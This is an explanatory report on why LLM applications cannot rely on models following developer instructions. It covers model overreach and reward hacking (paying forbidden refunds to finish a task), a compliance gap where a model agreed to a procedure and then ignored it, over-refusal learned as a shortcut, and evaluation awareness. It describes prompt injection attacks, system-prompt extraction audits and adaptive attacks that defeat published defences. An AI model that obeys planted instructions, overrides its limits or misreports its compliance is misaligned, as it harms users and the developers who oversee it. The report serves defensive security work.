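# Developer assumptions about model instruction-following and the security of applications built on language models

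## What is the assumption, and where does it enter an application?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a piece of text and produces a continuation of it. Providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train these models and sell access to them. Developers build software around a provider's model, such as a search engine that summarises web pages, an email client that drafts replies, or a shop's help desk. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) calls these products LLM-integrated applications. In each of them, the model processes some of the input, and the rest of the program uses the model's output.

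Developers control most of an application built on a language model by writing code, but they control the model itself by writing instructions in ordinary English. The instruction-following assumption is the belief that the model will reliably do what its developer or user says and disregard instructions from anyone else. Some developers state this assumption outright. More often, it is implicit in the design, wherever a rule that older software would have enforced in code exists only as an instruction to the model.

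### How such an application runs

The model receives the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, followed by the user's message. The application may add material it has fetched, such as a document, a search result or a database record. The provider's interface lets the developer label each piece with a role, such as "system" or "user", which makes the pieces look like separate inputs. But Hugging Face, which publishes widely used software for running models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model works on. The software converts the labelled messages into this one sequence, usually adding special tokens to mark where a message begins or ends. These markers help a model trained to respond to them, but they don't block any text.

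On its own a model can only produce text. To let it act, the developer describes a set of tools, giving each a name, an explanation in English and a list of the arguments it takes. In OpenAI's *Function calling*, its current guide for developers, the company sets out the exchange:

1. The application sends the model a prompt together with the list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, a piece of structured output that names a tool and supplies values for its arguments.
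3. The application runs the matching code with those values.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model returns a final answer, or more tool calls.

An agent is an application in which the model chooses a series of tool calls this way, receiving the result of each before choosing the next. OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the system message, so they are also part of the text.

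Anthropic tells developers in *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code, usually the developer's own, carries out every database query and every refund, and the developer could have written that code to refuse. Anthropic also tells developers that a model with tools comes to resemble an ordinary function in their program, and that they can connect it as they would any other typed interface. That is true of the form of a call. OpenAI's strict mode, for instance, makes the arguments match the format that the developer declared. But a refund of 5,000 pounds to the wrong person can have a valid format. Anthropic itself notes that, unlike with an ordinary interface, a language model picks the function based on the conversation. Anyone who can add text to the conversation can therefore affect which function the model picks.

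### A shop's support assistant

A shop might have a support assistant on its website, where customers sign in and type their questions. The developer gives the model three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. All three run under one service account, an identity that a program uses to log in to other systems. Because the assistant has to help every customer, the account can read every order, refund any payment and write to any address. In the system prompt, the developer tells the assistant to show customers only their own orders and to refer refunds above 50 pounds to a manager.

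The imaginary shop's design is close to what providers teach. In *Creating a customer service agent with client-side tools*, a tutorial on Anthropic's website, Albert (2024) builds a chatbot that retrieves customer details, looks up orders and cancels them. Its code acts on whatever customer or order number the model supplies. It has no login, no check of who owns an order and no system prompt, and in a test run the chatbot gives customer C1's email address to a user who simply asks for it. Albert uses invented data and tells readers that real functions would connect to a customer database, so the tutorial is evidence of the pattern developers learn, not of what any shop has deployed.

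Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a current guide that uses an insurance company as its example, again states the business rules as sentences for the model and calls them guardrails. One forbids promises and agreements the assistant isn't authorized to make. The sample code puts these guardrails in the first user message and only the assistant's identity in the system prompt. Unlike the shop's tools, which move money, the one tool in this example calculates a price quote, so a broken rule would cost the insurer fairly little.

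Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that the kettle in order 4817 arrived broken and that she would like her 30 pounds back.

1. The application joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions and her message, and sends the whole to the model.
2. The model outputs a look-up call for order 4817, and the code runs the query under the service account. No code compares the order with the customer's login. Had she mistyped the number, the same query would have fetched a stranger's name and address, and only the model's compliance would have kept them off her screen.
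3. The code adds the order record to the conversation. Besides the price and the date, the record holds free text: a gift message from the buyer, perhaps, or a note from the warehouse. Whether that text counts as information or as a fresh instruction depends on the model alone.
4. The model outputs a refund call for 30 pounds. The payment system accepts any amount from the service account, so the 50-pound limit has no existence outside the prompt.
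5. The model outputs an email call with an address and a message confirming the refund. The developer wrote no rule about recipients. The design simply relies on the model to choose the customer's own address and to leave other people's orders out of the message.
6. The model outputs a closing reply, and the application shows it to the customer.

Nothing goes wrong here, and a developer who tests the assistant on similar requests will see it work. But from the look-up to the email, the shop has no security boundary around what the model may do on a customer's behalf. A security boundary is a point where a system enforces who may do what, regardless of the input. The sign-in page is one, because a wrong password fails however the visitor words the request. A line of code that compared each refund with 50 pounds would be another. That line would be a deterministic control, because it gives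 the same result whatever the model outputs.

The service account also violates least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. The kettle request needs one order, one refund of 30 pounds and one email address, but the account gives access to all orders, payments and email addresses throughout every conversation.

OpenAI recommends both approaches in a single list of best practices. It advises developers to use the system prompt to describe when, and when not, to use each function. It also advises them not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the application has the order number from an earlier menu, the code should supply it and the refund tool should take no arguments. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also helps security, because the model cannot refund the wrong order if it cannot specify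 one. A redesign of the shop's assistant would start with this change.

### Three claims inside the assumption

A developer who relies on the model in this way assumes that it does what the developer wrote, that it does what the user meant, and that it can distinguish their instructions from text written by anyone else. Each assumption can be false while the others hold, and each can fail even without an attacker.

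Consider the claim that the model does what the developer wrote. At the end of a long and unhappy conversation a customer asks for 80 pounds back on a coat, and the model issues the refund when it should have referred her to a manager. No one has attacked anything. In its support guide, Anthropic advises developers to aim for 95 percent accuracy or better in passing conversations to a human when they need one. That is a sensible target for quality of service. As the enforcement of a spending limit it would be weak: a shop that met it exactly would see 50 of every 1,000 such conversations fail to reach the manager. (The wording of the rule leaves a gap as well. Two refunds of 40 pounds on the same coat obey it to the letter.)

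An attacker can deliberately cause the same refund by typing text written to make the model ignore the limit. Text that makes a model act against the instructions it was meant to follow is called a prompt injection. The injection is direct when the user types it.

The model may also obey the developer and still not do what the user meant. Suppose a customer asks whether she could return a jug, because she is curious about the policy, and the model refunds it. The jug was hers and cost 20 pounds, so the refund broke neither of the developer's rules. An attacker can also cause this kind of failure. Greshake and colleagues describe how someone can lead users to copy text from a website and paste it into a chatbot without reading it closely. In the shop's case, the text might be a ready-made letter of complaint with a request near the end to send the order details to a second address. The customer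 pastes the letter into her message while logged in to her account. A model that sorted every message correctly by sender would still send the email, because the request is in the customer's message.

The remaining claim is that the model can distinguish the developer's and the user's words from everyone else's. Security writers call text untrusted content if someone other than the developer or the authorised user may have written it, and the shop's order records contain a lot of it. For example, a warehouse worker leaves a note telling colleagues that buyers of a faulty batch should get refunds. A customer who is happy with her kettle from that batch asks for a copy of her receipt. The model processes the note with the rest of the record and issues a refund. The worker meant no harm and was not writing to a model.

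An attacker can exploit the same weakness. He buys a 200-pound gift for an acquaintance and writes instructions for the model in the gift message. When the acquaintance asks the assistant about delivery, the model refunds the full price to the attacker's card, which he used to buy the gift. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text reaches the model through untrusted content and he never talks to the assistant himself. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives an example from recruitment. A system asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV that the model follows as an instruction to approve the CV. David C is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the article in December 2025.

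### The confused deputy

The harm in all these cases depends on what the service account can do, and security engineers had a name for this arrangement long before LLMs. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges induces to use them on his behalf. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, gives an example he calls nearly true, from a shared computer at Tymshare. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there, and the billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file as the destination, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

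Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having permissions from two sources, its own and its user's, with no way to specify which a given write relied on. He also noticed that the code for the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The shop's refund function could have a similar history. It may have been safe for years on a staff screen, where an employee decided on each refund, but adding it to the model's list of tools removed that check.

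Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the risk. He tells them to measure the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. In the shop's case, the attacker could read any order, refund any payment and send email in the shop's name.

### Where the term came from

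Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3, an OpenAI model, produce something else instead. Willison, a software developer, pointed out that people were already building products on GPT-3 by joining a fixed prompt to whatever the user typed. He compared the flaw to SQL injection, in which a programmer pastes a user's input into a database query and the database executes part of it as a command.

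Others had identified prompt injection earlier but received less notice. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says the company privately reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, also credits Jon Cefalu with the first report that May. The term "prompt injection" goes back at least to a 13 May 2022 post by Twitter user @himbodhisattva, whom Willison credited in 2025 with coining it four months before he did.

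Indirect prompt injection came to light in 2023. Until then, as Greshake and colleagues observed, people had assumed the attacker was the person typing. Their paper showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat, when it processed the page open in a user's browser, could follow instructions in that page even if the user couldn't see them. It also described how an attacker might deliver such instructions by email, or in code that a programming assistant draws on.

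Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the user's data separately. In a 2022 post, Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that this was looking extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture. David C's December 2025 account makes the developer's assumption part of the definition of prompt injection, which it describes as developers joining their instructions to untrusted content and then treating the model's response "as if there were a robust boundary" between the two.

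## Why is a model that usually follows instructions not a safeguard?

The shop's 50-pound limit holds only if the model gives the developer's sentence more weight than a customer's. A standard language model learns to do this in training, but nothing in its architecture guarantees it, so the model does it on most inputs and fails on some.

### Role labels in a single sequence

A model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. A standard model has one embedding per token, so the word "refund" becomes the same numbers whether the developer wrote it in the system prompt or a stranger wrote it in a gift message. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the embedding doesn't indicate whether the model should execute a token or merely process it, so the model has to infer that from context.

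Later layers then combine information from all positions in the sequence. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this step into two parts. In simplified form, the result at any position is

h = Σ (trusted positions) αⱼvⱼ + Σ (untrusted positions) αⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is the information from position j and αⱼ is the weight that the model gives it. The architecture doesn't fix the untrusted weights at zero. The model calculates them afresh for each input, and an attacker's text is part of that input.

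The role markers are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text and affect the result in the same way. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts that people used to type "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts to get an answer instead of a continuation, and that providers later replaced these words with special tags that software inserts. This is an improvement, because an attacker normally can't write the tags. But the tags are still "conventions, not architectural separation" (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*).

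### How training builds a ranking

In 2024, OpenAI's researchers observed that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and strangers. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training models on an explicit ranking, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text from tools. They made two kinds of training example:

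- For requests that fit the developer's instructions, they took a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and spread its parts over different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
- For requests that conflict with those instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked text. Where no sensible answer was possible, they trained it to refuse.

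They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples. The fine-tuned model resisted attacks much better, including some types they had left out of training. But they warned that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

OpenAI has since added a developer rank between its own system messages and the user's, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the whole ranking as a procedure. Start with every possible reply. Take the roles in order (system, developer, user, tool), and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that the i-th role's instructions allow. Then

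Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have a reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

At the shop, the developer's rule requires the model to refer an 80-pound refund to a manager. If a customer demands the money at once, no reply can satisfy both her demand and the rule, so the procedure drops her demand. If she also asks for the answer in Spanish, the procedure keeps that request, because a referral can be in Spanish.

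A program that carried out this procedure would be a deterministic control, but no such program runs when the assistant is in use. Guo and colleagues use the procedure to decide what to reward in training. They write tasks with a rule that code can check, such as never revealing a certain PIN. A second model writes lower-ranked messages meant to make the model in training break the rule, tries them on it, and revises them. A short program grades each reply, and reinforcement learning makes replies that pass more likely. This training shifts the model's probabilities, but the model still produces its replies one probable token at a time.

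The method is also changing. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how system and user instructions relate before answering. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds its examples from pairs of competing text-processing instructions and runs both instructions as programs to produce the right and wrong answers.

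### Text that sounds like a trusted role

Ye and colleagues studied how role tags affect models' internal activations. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the activations. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

They then put messages written by real users inside tool tags, as if the text had come from a web page. On average, the classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 percent across four models, and "tool" never got above 20 percent. The tags had some effect, but far less than the way the text was written. In one model, replacing the correct tag with the tool tag lowered the "user" probability from 99.7 to 87.6 percent.

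In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of secrets. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the words around it, sometimes just by stating that the following text came from the user. The attack worked 2 percent of the time when the classifier's "user" reading for the command was lowest and 70 percent of the time when it was highest.

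A separate experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers added fake reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of the target model's own reasoning. Absurd reasons, such as the user's green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. When another model rephrased the fake reasoning to keep the argument but remove that style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. They infer that models resist familiar attacks because training covered similar ones, not because the models identify where text came from. Their classifier results cover only four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles more clearly. If the inference is right, though, a developer can't conclude much about how a model will handle a new attack from its success against old ones.

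### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison's comparison with SQL injection suggests a remedy, and it's worth seeing exactly why the remedy works for databases. Suppose the shop has an old web page that looks up an order by pasting whatever the visitor types into a database command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '4817'`

A visitor who types `4817' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early. The condition is now true for every order, and the database returns them all. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a gap in it:

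`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?`

The database determines the command's structure from this text alone. The program supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the gap. The database compares the whole string, quotation marks included, with the order numbers and finds no match. It doesn't need to recognise an attack, so the protection also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

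A developer can write a prompt with a gap for the customer's message, but the gap only helps to assemble the text. The model receives the finished sequence. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'", so the model has no earlier step that determines which parts are commands.

Most applications also need the text in the gap to affect what the model does. An assistant that answers questions about an order has to interpret the gift message, whereas a database only has to store it. And a customer who writes "in Spanish, please" is giving an instruction the shop wants the model to follow. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid injections by never following lower-ranked instructions, but that this would make it much less useful.

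David C therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Researchers are trying to detect injections, train models to rank instructions above data, and mark the data more clearly. In his view, these methods all overlay the distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make it, so he calls the model an inherently confusable deputy. He thinks it's "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

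### Could a different architecture add the separation?

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) supports David C's description of existing models. None of the nine models it tested had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Better prompts and fine-tuning didn't produce a model that separated them reliably and remained useful.

Zverev and colleagues then tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. Their method, ASIDE, gives every token a second embedding for when it is data. This is the ordinary embedding with each pair of numbers rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The application decides which parts of the input are data, such as the body of every email, and nothing written in the email can change that. This makes ASIDE closer to a parameterised query than any delimiter is.

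The rotation helped more on one benchmark than on another. Averaged over six models, it cut the success rate of injections hidden in text from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on the first and from 45 to 36 percent on the second. When the researchers gave injected text the instruction embedding instead of the data embedding, the model followed it almost twice as often, so the rotation caused the improvement.

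In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Zverev and colleagues examined most closely, a simple classifier could read the role of every token from its embedding without error. Yet on a third benchmark the modified model still followed 41 percent of the injected instructions, against 43 percent for the standard version. Mistral 7B improved from 33 to 10 percent on the same benchmark. Training still determined how much difference the role information in the embeddings made. These were small models without safety training, tested in single exchanges, and the researchers suggest combining the method with other defences.

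Pant and colleagues argue that no amount of training can turn such a tendency into a guarantee. Suppose someone has to judge from a model's internal representation whether a piece of text is trusted, and half of all pieces are. The lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible judge would be wrong 1 percent of the time. They add that an attacker can encode the same request in endlessly many ways, while training covers a finite number.

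The argument comes from a preprint by independent researchers, who assume the overlap for representations deep inside the model without proving it. The Llama result shows that a model can follow an injection even when the source can be identified perfectly from the model's embeddings, so mistaking the source can't be the whole explanation. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict how often a model will fail.

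It also doesn't apply to every system. Pant and colleagues exempt models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models in which a hard mask stops untrusted text from reaching the parts that control actions, and systems in which something outside the model authorises each action. Any developer can use the last of these today. So David C's description fits ordinary current models well but may not fit every future design.

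### Ordinary inputs and the worst input

Suppose the shop's developer tests the assistant on 1,000 typical conversations and finds one wrong refund. Her test estimates how likely the model is to break the rule, on average, for the kind of message customers send, but security depends on how likely it is to break the rule on the worst input an attacker could write.

These two numbers can be very far apart. A model might break the refund rule only in response to one peculiar sentence. Its average would look nearly perfect, but whoever found the sentence could collect refunds until someone noticed. Testing more ordinary conversations would hardly help, because no ordinary customer would type that sentence.

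Guo and colleagues tested their model, a version of GPT-5-Mini with the extra training, against both fixed attacks and attackers who could adapt. It resisted every attack in a fixed set of injections aimed at agents. They also paid 127 people to attack it on the simpler rule-keeping tasks, letting them refine their attempts and usually offering a 510-dollar bounty for the successful attackers to share. These people succeeded on 11.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 36.2 percent for the model before the training. The results from the fixed set and the human attackers aren't exactly comparable because the tasks differed. But the researchers also trained another model to attack this one. Its success rate rose from a low starting point as it learned, and a fixed test would have recorded only that starting point.

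### What happens over many attempts

Even without a skilled attacker, a small failure rate adds up. If the model fails with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance that it holds every time in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails to follow its instructions in 1 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is also about 63 percent after 1,000 attempts. Keeping the chance of any failure in those 1,000 attempts below 1 percent would require a model that fails about once in 100,000 attempts. An attacker can send 1,000 messages with a short script and may need only one to succeed.

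In Guo and colleagues' data, about 0.4 percent of attempts against the better-trained model succeeded, and each task received about 52 attempts. With these figures, the formula gives a rough estimate that attackers would break 19 percent of tasks, but they broke 11.7 percent. One likely reason is that some tasks are easier to break than others, so the successes are concentrated on those tasks.

Assuming that attempts are independent can make the formula too pessimistic, because resending a text that has already failed may add very little to the attacker's chances. In other respects the formula is far too optimistic. Attackers learn from each refusal, so their fiftieth attempt is usually better than their first. Once they have a text that works, it will probably work again, perhaps in every application with the same model and a similar prompt. The 0.1 percent from the developer's tests then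 no longer applies to the attacker's attempts.

### Failures without an attacker

Many breaches need no attacker, because the model's instructions can conflict. *HIPO* (2026), another study of hierarchy training, gives the example of a user who wants a direct factual answer from an assistant whose system prompt forbids answers and allows only questions in return. The ranking settles that case in the developer's favour, if the model follows it. It doesn't help when the developer's own rules conflict. A shop might tell its assistant to settle every complaint within the conversation, and also to refer large refunds to a manager. Guo and colleagues gave a model checking for violations a policy that the later of two instructions with equal authority wins. Under that policy, whether a customer gets an 80-pound refund could depend on which of the shop's two rules comes later in the prompt.

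Earlier research also found that system prompts lose priority as they get longer, and Ye and colleagues offer an explanation. Their classifier's "system" reading fell steadily as tokens got further from the start, and inserting system tags made no difference. A rule near the end of a long prompt may therefore have lower priority than one at the top, even though the developer gave both the same label.

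Other rules don't cover every case. The shop's prompt tells the assistant to show customers only their own orders, and a woman asks about a parcel her husband ordered to their shared address with her card. The developer never decided whose order that is, so the model's answer depends on what its training makes most likely and may differ from one conversation to the next.

A model may also break a restriction to finish its task. Suppose the assistant has been told not to use its refund tool, but it gets an error when it tries to refer a refund because no manager is available. The customer is unhappy, and the refund tool still works. If the model's training rewarded solving problems and rarely checked how it solved them, it is more likely to pay the refund than to follow the restriction. Guo and colleagues describe the general problem as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to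 the reward.

Providers can't fix this just by training models more on restrictions, because a model can also learn to refuse as a shortcut. When Guo and colleagues removed from their training data the harmless requests that only looked forbidden, the model refused far more often, and its average score for handling such requests properly fell from 0.95 to 0.83.

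## How often do current models fail to follow their developers' instructions?

Published failure rates for models released in 2026 vary widely, even for a single model. Attackers who had 200 attempts at Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in one test and succeeded 78.6 percent of the time in another. The tests also measure different things. Some check whether a model follows the developer's rules when everyone behaves normally. Others give the model user instructions that conflict with the developer's, or plant instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The number of attempts ranges from one to 200, and a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing that number.

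### Rules that nobody is attacking

For most of its conversations, the shop needs to know how often the assistant breaks the 50-pound rule with an honest customer. Good current figures for this are scarce. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), which tests whether system prompts can stop 22 models from cheating on cybersecurity tasks, reviews some older evidence. One study found that models often broke system-prompt rules when their inputs conflicted, even though nobody meant harm. Another found that models favoured certain types of rule regardless of which one the prompt ranked higher, and that signs of authority or expertise in the text influenced them more than the order of the prompts.

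The same review describes what Shin calls the compliance gap, in which a model agrees to follow a procedure and then doesn't. In one evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, agreed every time and never complied. This is an extreme result from a single evaluation, so it is weak evidence of how often models break rules in general. But it does show that asking the shop's assistant whether it will refer large refunds to a manager doesn't establish whether it will.

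*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu et al., 2025) and *AgentIF* (Qi et al., 2025), which covers instruction-following in agents, are also relevant benchmarks. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) cites both. Neither benchmark covers models released in 2026.

Providers also study how their agents behave on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. However, the flags include behaviour other than breaking developer instructions, and the ratio doesn't show how often either model misbehaves. OpenAI cautions in a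 9 September note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and refers readers to its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test.

System prompts still affect how models behave. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product further improved how the model handled harmful requests. But a developer who adds a rule and sees the model's behaviour improve still doesn't know how often the model will break that rule.

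### When a user works against the developer

OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated agent that attacks its models, to test whether a user can override instructions from the system or the developer. It reports a score of 99.99 percent for Astra. If the score counts single attempts, about one attack in 10,000 succeeded. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train the model, so the score may be a better measure of resistance to attacks like GPT-Red's than to attacks a determined person would invent.

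NEVAN, the audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, covers 363 models, while earlier studies of this type tested between two and ten. The researchers took the text models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many providers' models through one interface, removed duplicates, and froze the list on 6 October 2026. They gave each model a system prompt containing the same random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a researcher, then posed as the user and tried to get the code. A model failed if the exact code appeared in any of its replies.

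The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82 percent. Another 50 replied normally but never gave the code, and the researchers list them as pending. The researchers discarded the other 17, which they couldn't test this way because, for instance, a model produced only audio or required proof of age. The agent also got the code from four models released after the freeze, for a total of 300.

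At least 268 of the 296 models that failed revealed the code after a single user message, and the agent broke 59 of the 296 while working alone for about five and a half hours. The researcher then steered the agent through roughly 2,700 more conversations with the remaining models and got only one more code.

The 82 percent is the share of models that failed at least once, not the rate at which they fail. The agent dropped each model after its first failure, so a model that reveals the code in half of all conversations and one that does so in one of 500 would be counted the same. Estimating a failure rate would have required repeating the same attempts on every model and counting the successes. The design also distorts comparisons between methods, because the agent tried some methods while the easiest models were still on the list and others after they had been dropped. Of the 300 successes,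 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French, which the agent tried first.

A successful attempt proves that the model put a user's request above an explicit developer instruction at least once. A model's pending status, meaning that no attempt has succeeded yet, proves much less because the next attempt might work. The researchers call this one-way evidence.

The audit is limited evidence about customer data because the system prompt never stated the code's purpose. If the prompt had labeled the same 16 characters a database password, a model trained to protect passwords might have refused more often. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues leave that test to later work. For the shop, the audit is good evidence that a customer can sometimes override the developer's instructions, but it doesn't show that the assistant would pay a forbidden refund, because the models had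 no tools.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic did well. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are all among the 50 pending models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 revealed the code, as did recent models from other companies, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Newer models in a family did not always do better. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed the code even though GPT-5 had not.

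Applications built on these models show similar weaknesses. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Ogundoyin and colleagues examined 14,904 custom GPTs, assistants that people build on OpenAI's platform. The study found that 92.2 percent were vulnerable to attempts to extract the system prompt.

### Instructions planted in what the model reads

The best comparison of models from different providers uses an indirect prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI systems by attacking them. Anthropic ran its own and its rivals' models on the benchmark for the Opus 5 system card. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report the results.

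| Model | Provider | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Attackers succeeded more often with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1 percent) than with 15 attempts against Opus 5. OpenAI's Astra, released after these results, resisted 99.79 percent of attempts on OpenAI's own test of indirect injection, up from 96.23 percent. About one attempt in 480 still succeeded. These results can't be used to rank Astra against Opus 5, because the attacks were different and OpenAI's figure counts single attempts, while the table counts sets of 15.

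Repeated attempts raise the risk more for some models and tasks than for others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a different Gray Swan test, in which attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with 10 and 63 percent with 100. If attempts were independent, the success rate would rise from 4.7 percent to about 38 percent after 10 attempts and 99 percent after 100. The real figures are lower, again probably because some targets are harder than others.

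How often attacks succeed can depend as much on the task as on the model. According to VentureBeat's summary of Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A developer who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk for an agent that clicks through a web shop.

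Opus 5 did far better as a browser agent. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in any of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Zero successful attacks in 129 trials is still statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, and even that limit assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, which they can't be.

Developers can't make these comparisons for every model. In a survey of provider documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for Opus 4.8 on four kinds of task, with figures for repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, which covered known attacks on one kind of task. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

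### What happens when attackers adapt

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can be almost worthless as evidence that a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, demonstrated this on 12 published defences. Some of them target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get content that the model's provider forbids. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

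For each defence, the researchers chose an attacker that could keep revising its text in response to the results. Most of these attackers were automated, but the researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
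| Training the model on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The same defences had worked well against fixed attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which make the developer's or user's real task stand out in the prompt, kept attack success as low as 1 percent against the benchmark's standard attacks. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, attack success rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded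 in all of them.

The percentages are best read as the share of test cases in which a persistent attacker eventually found a text that worked, not as the chance that any one message succeeds. The attackers had a lot of computing power, and when attacking filters, the automated attacker could see the filter's confidence in each verdict. A customer typing into the shop's website would see only the replies. But the human participants still succeeded everywhere, often with little information about the system they were attacking. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks but don't make an application robust.

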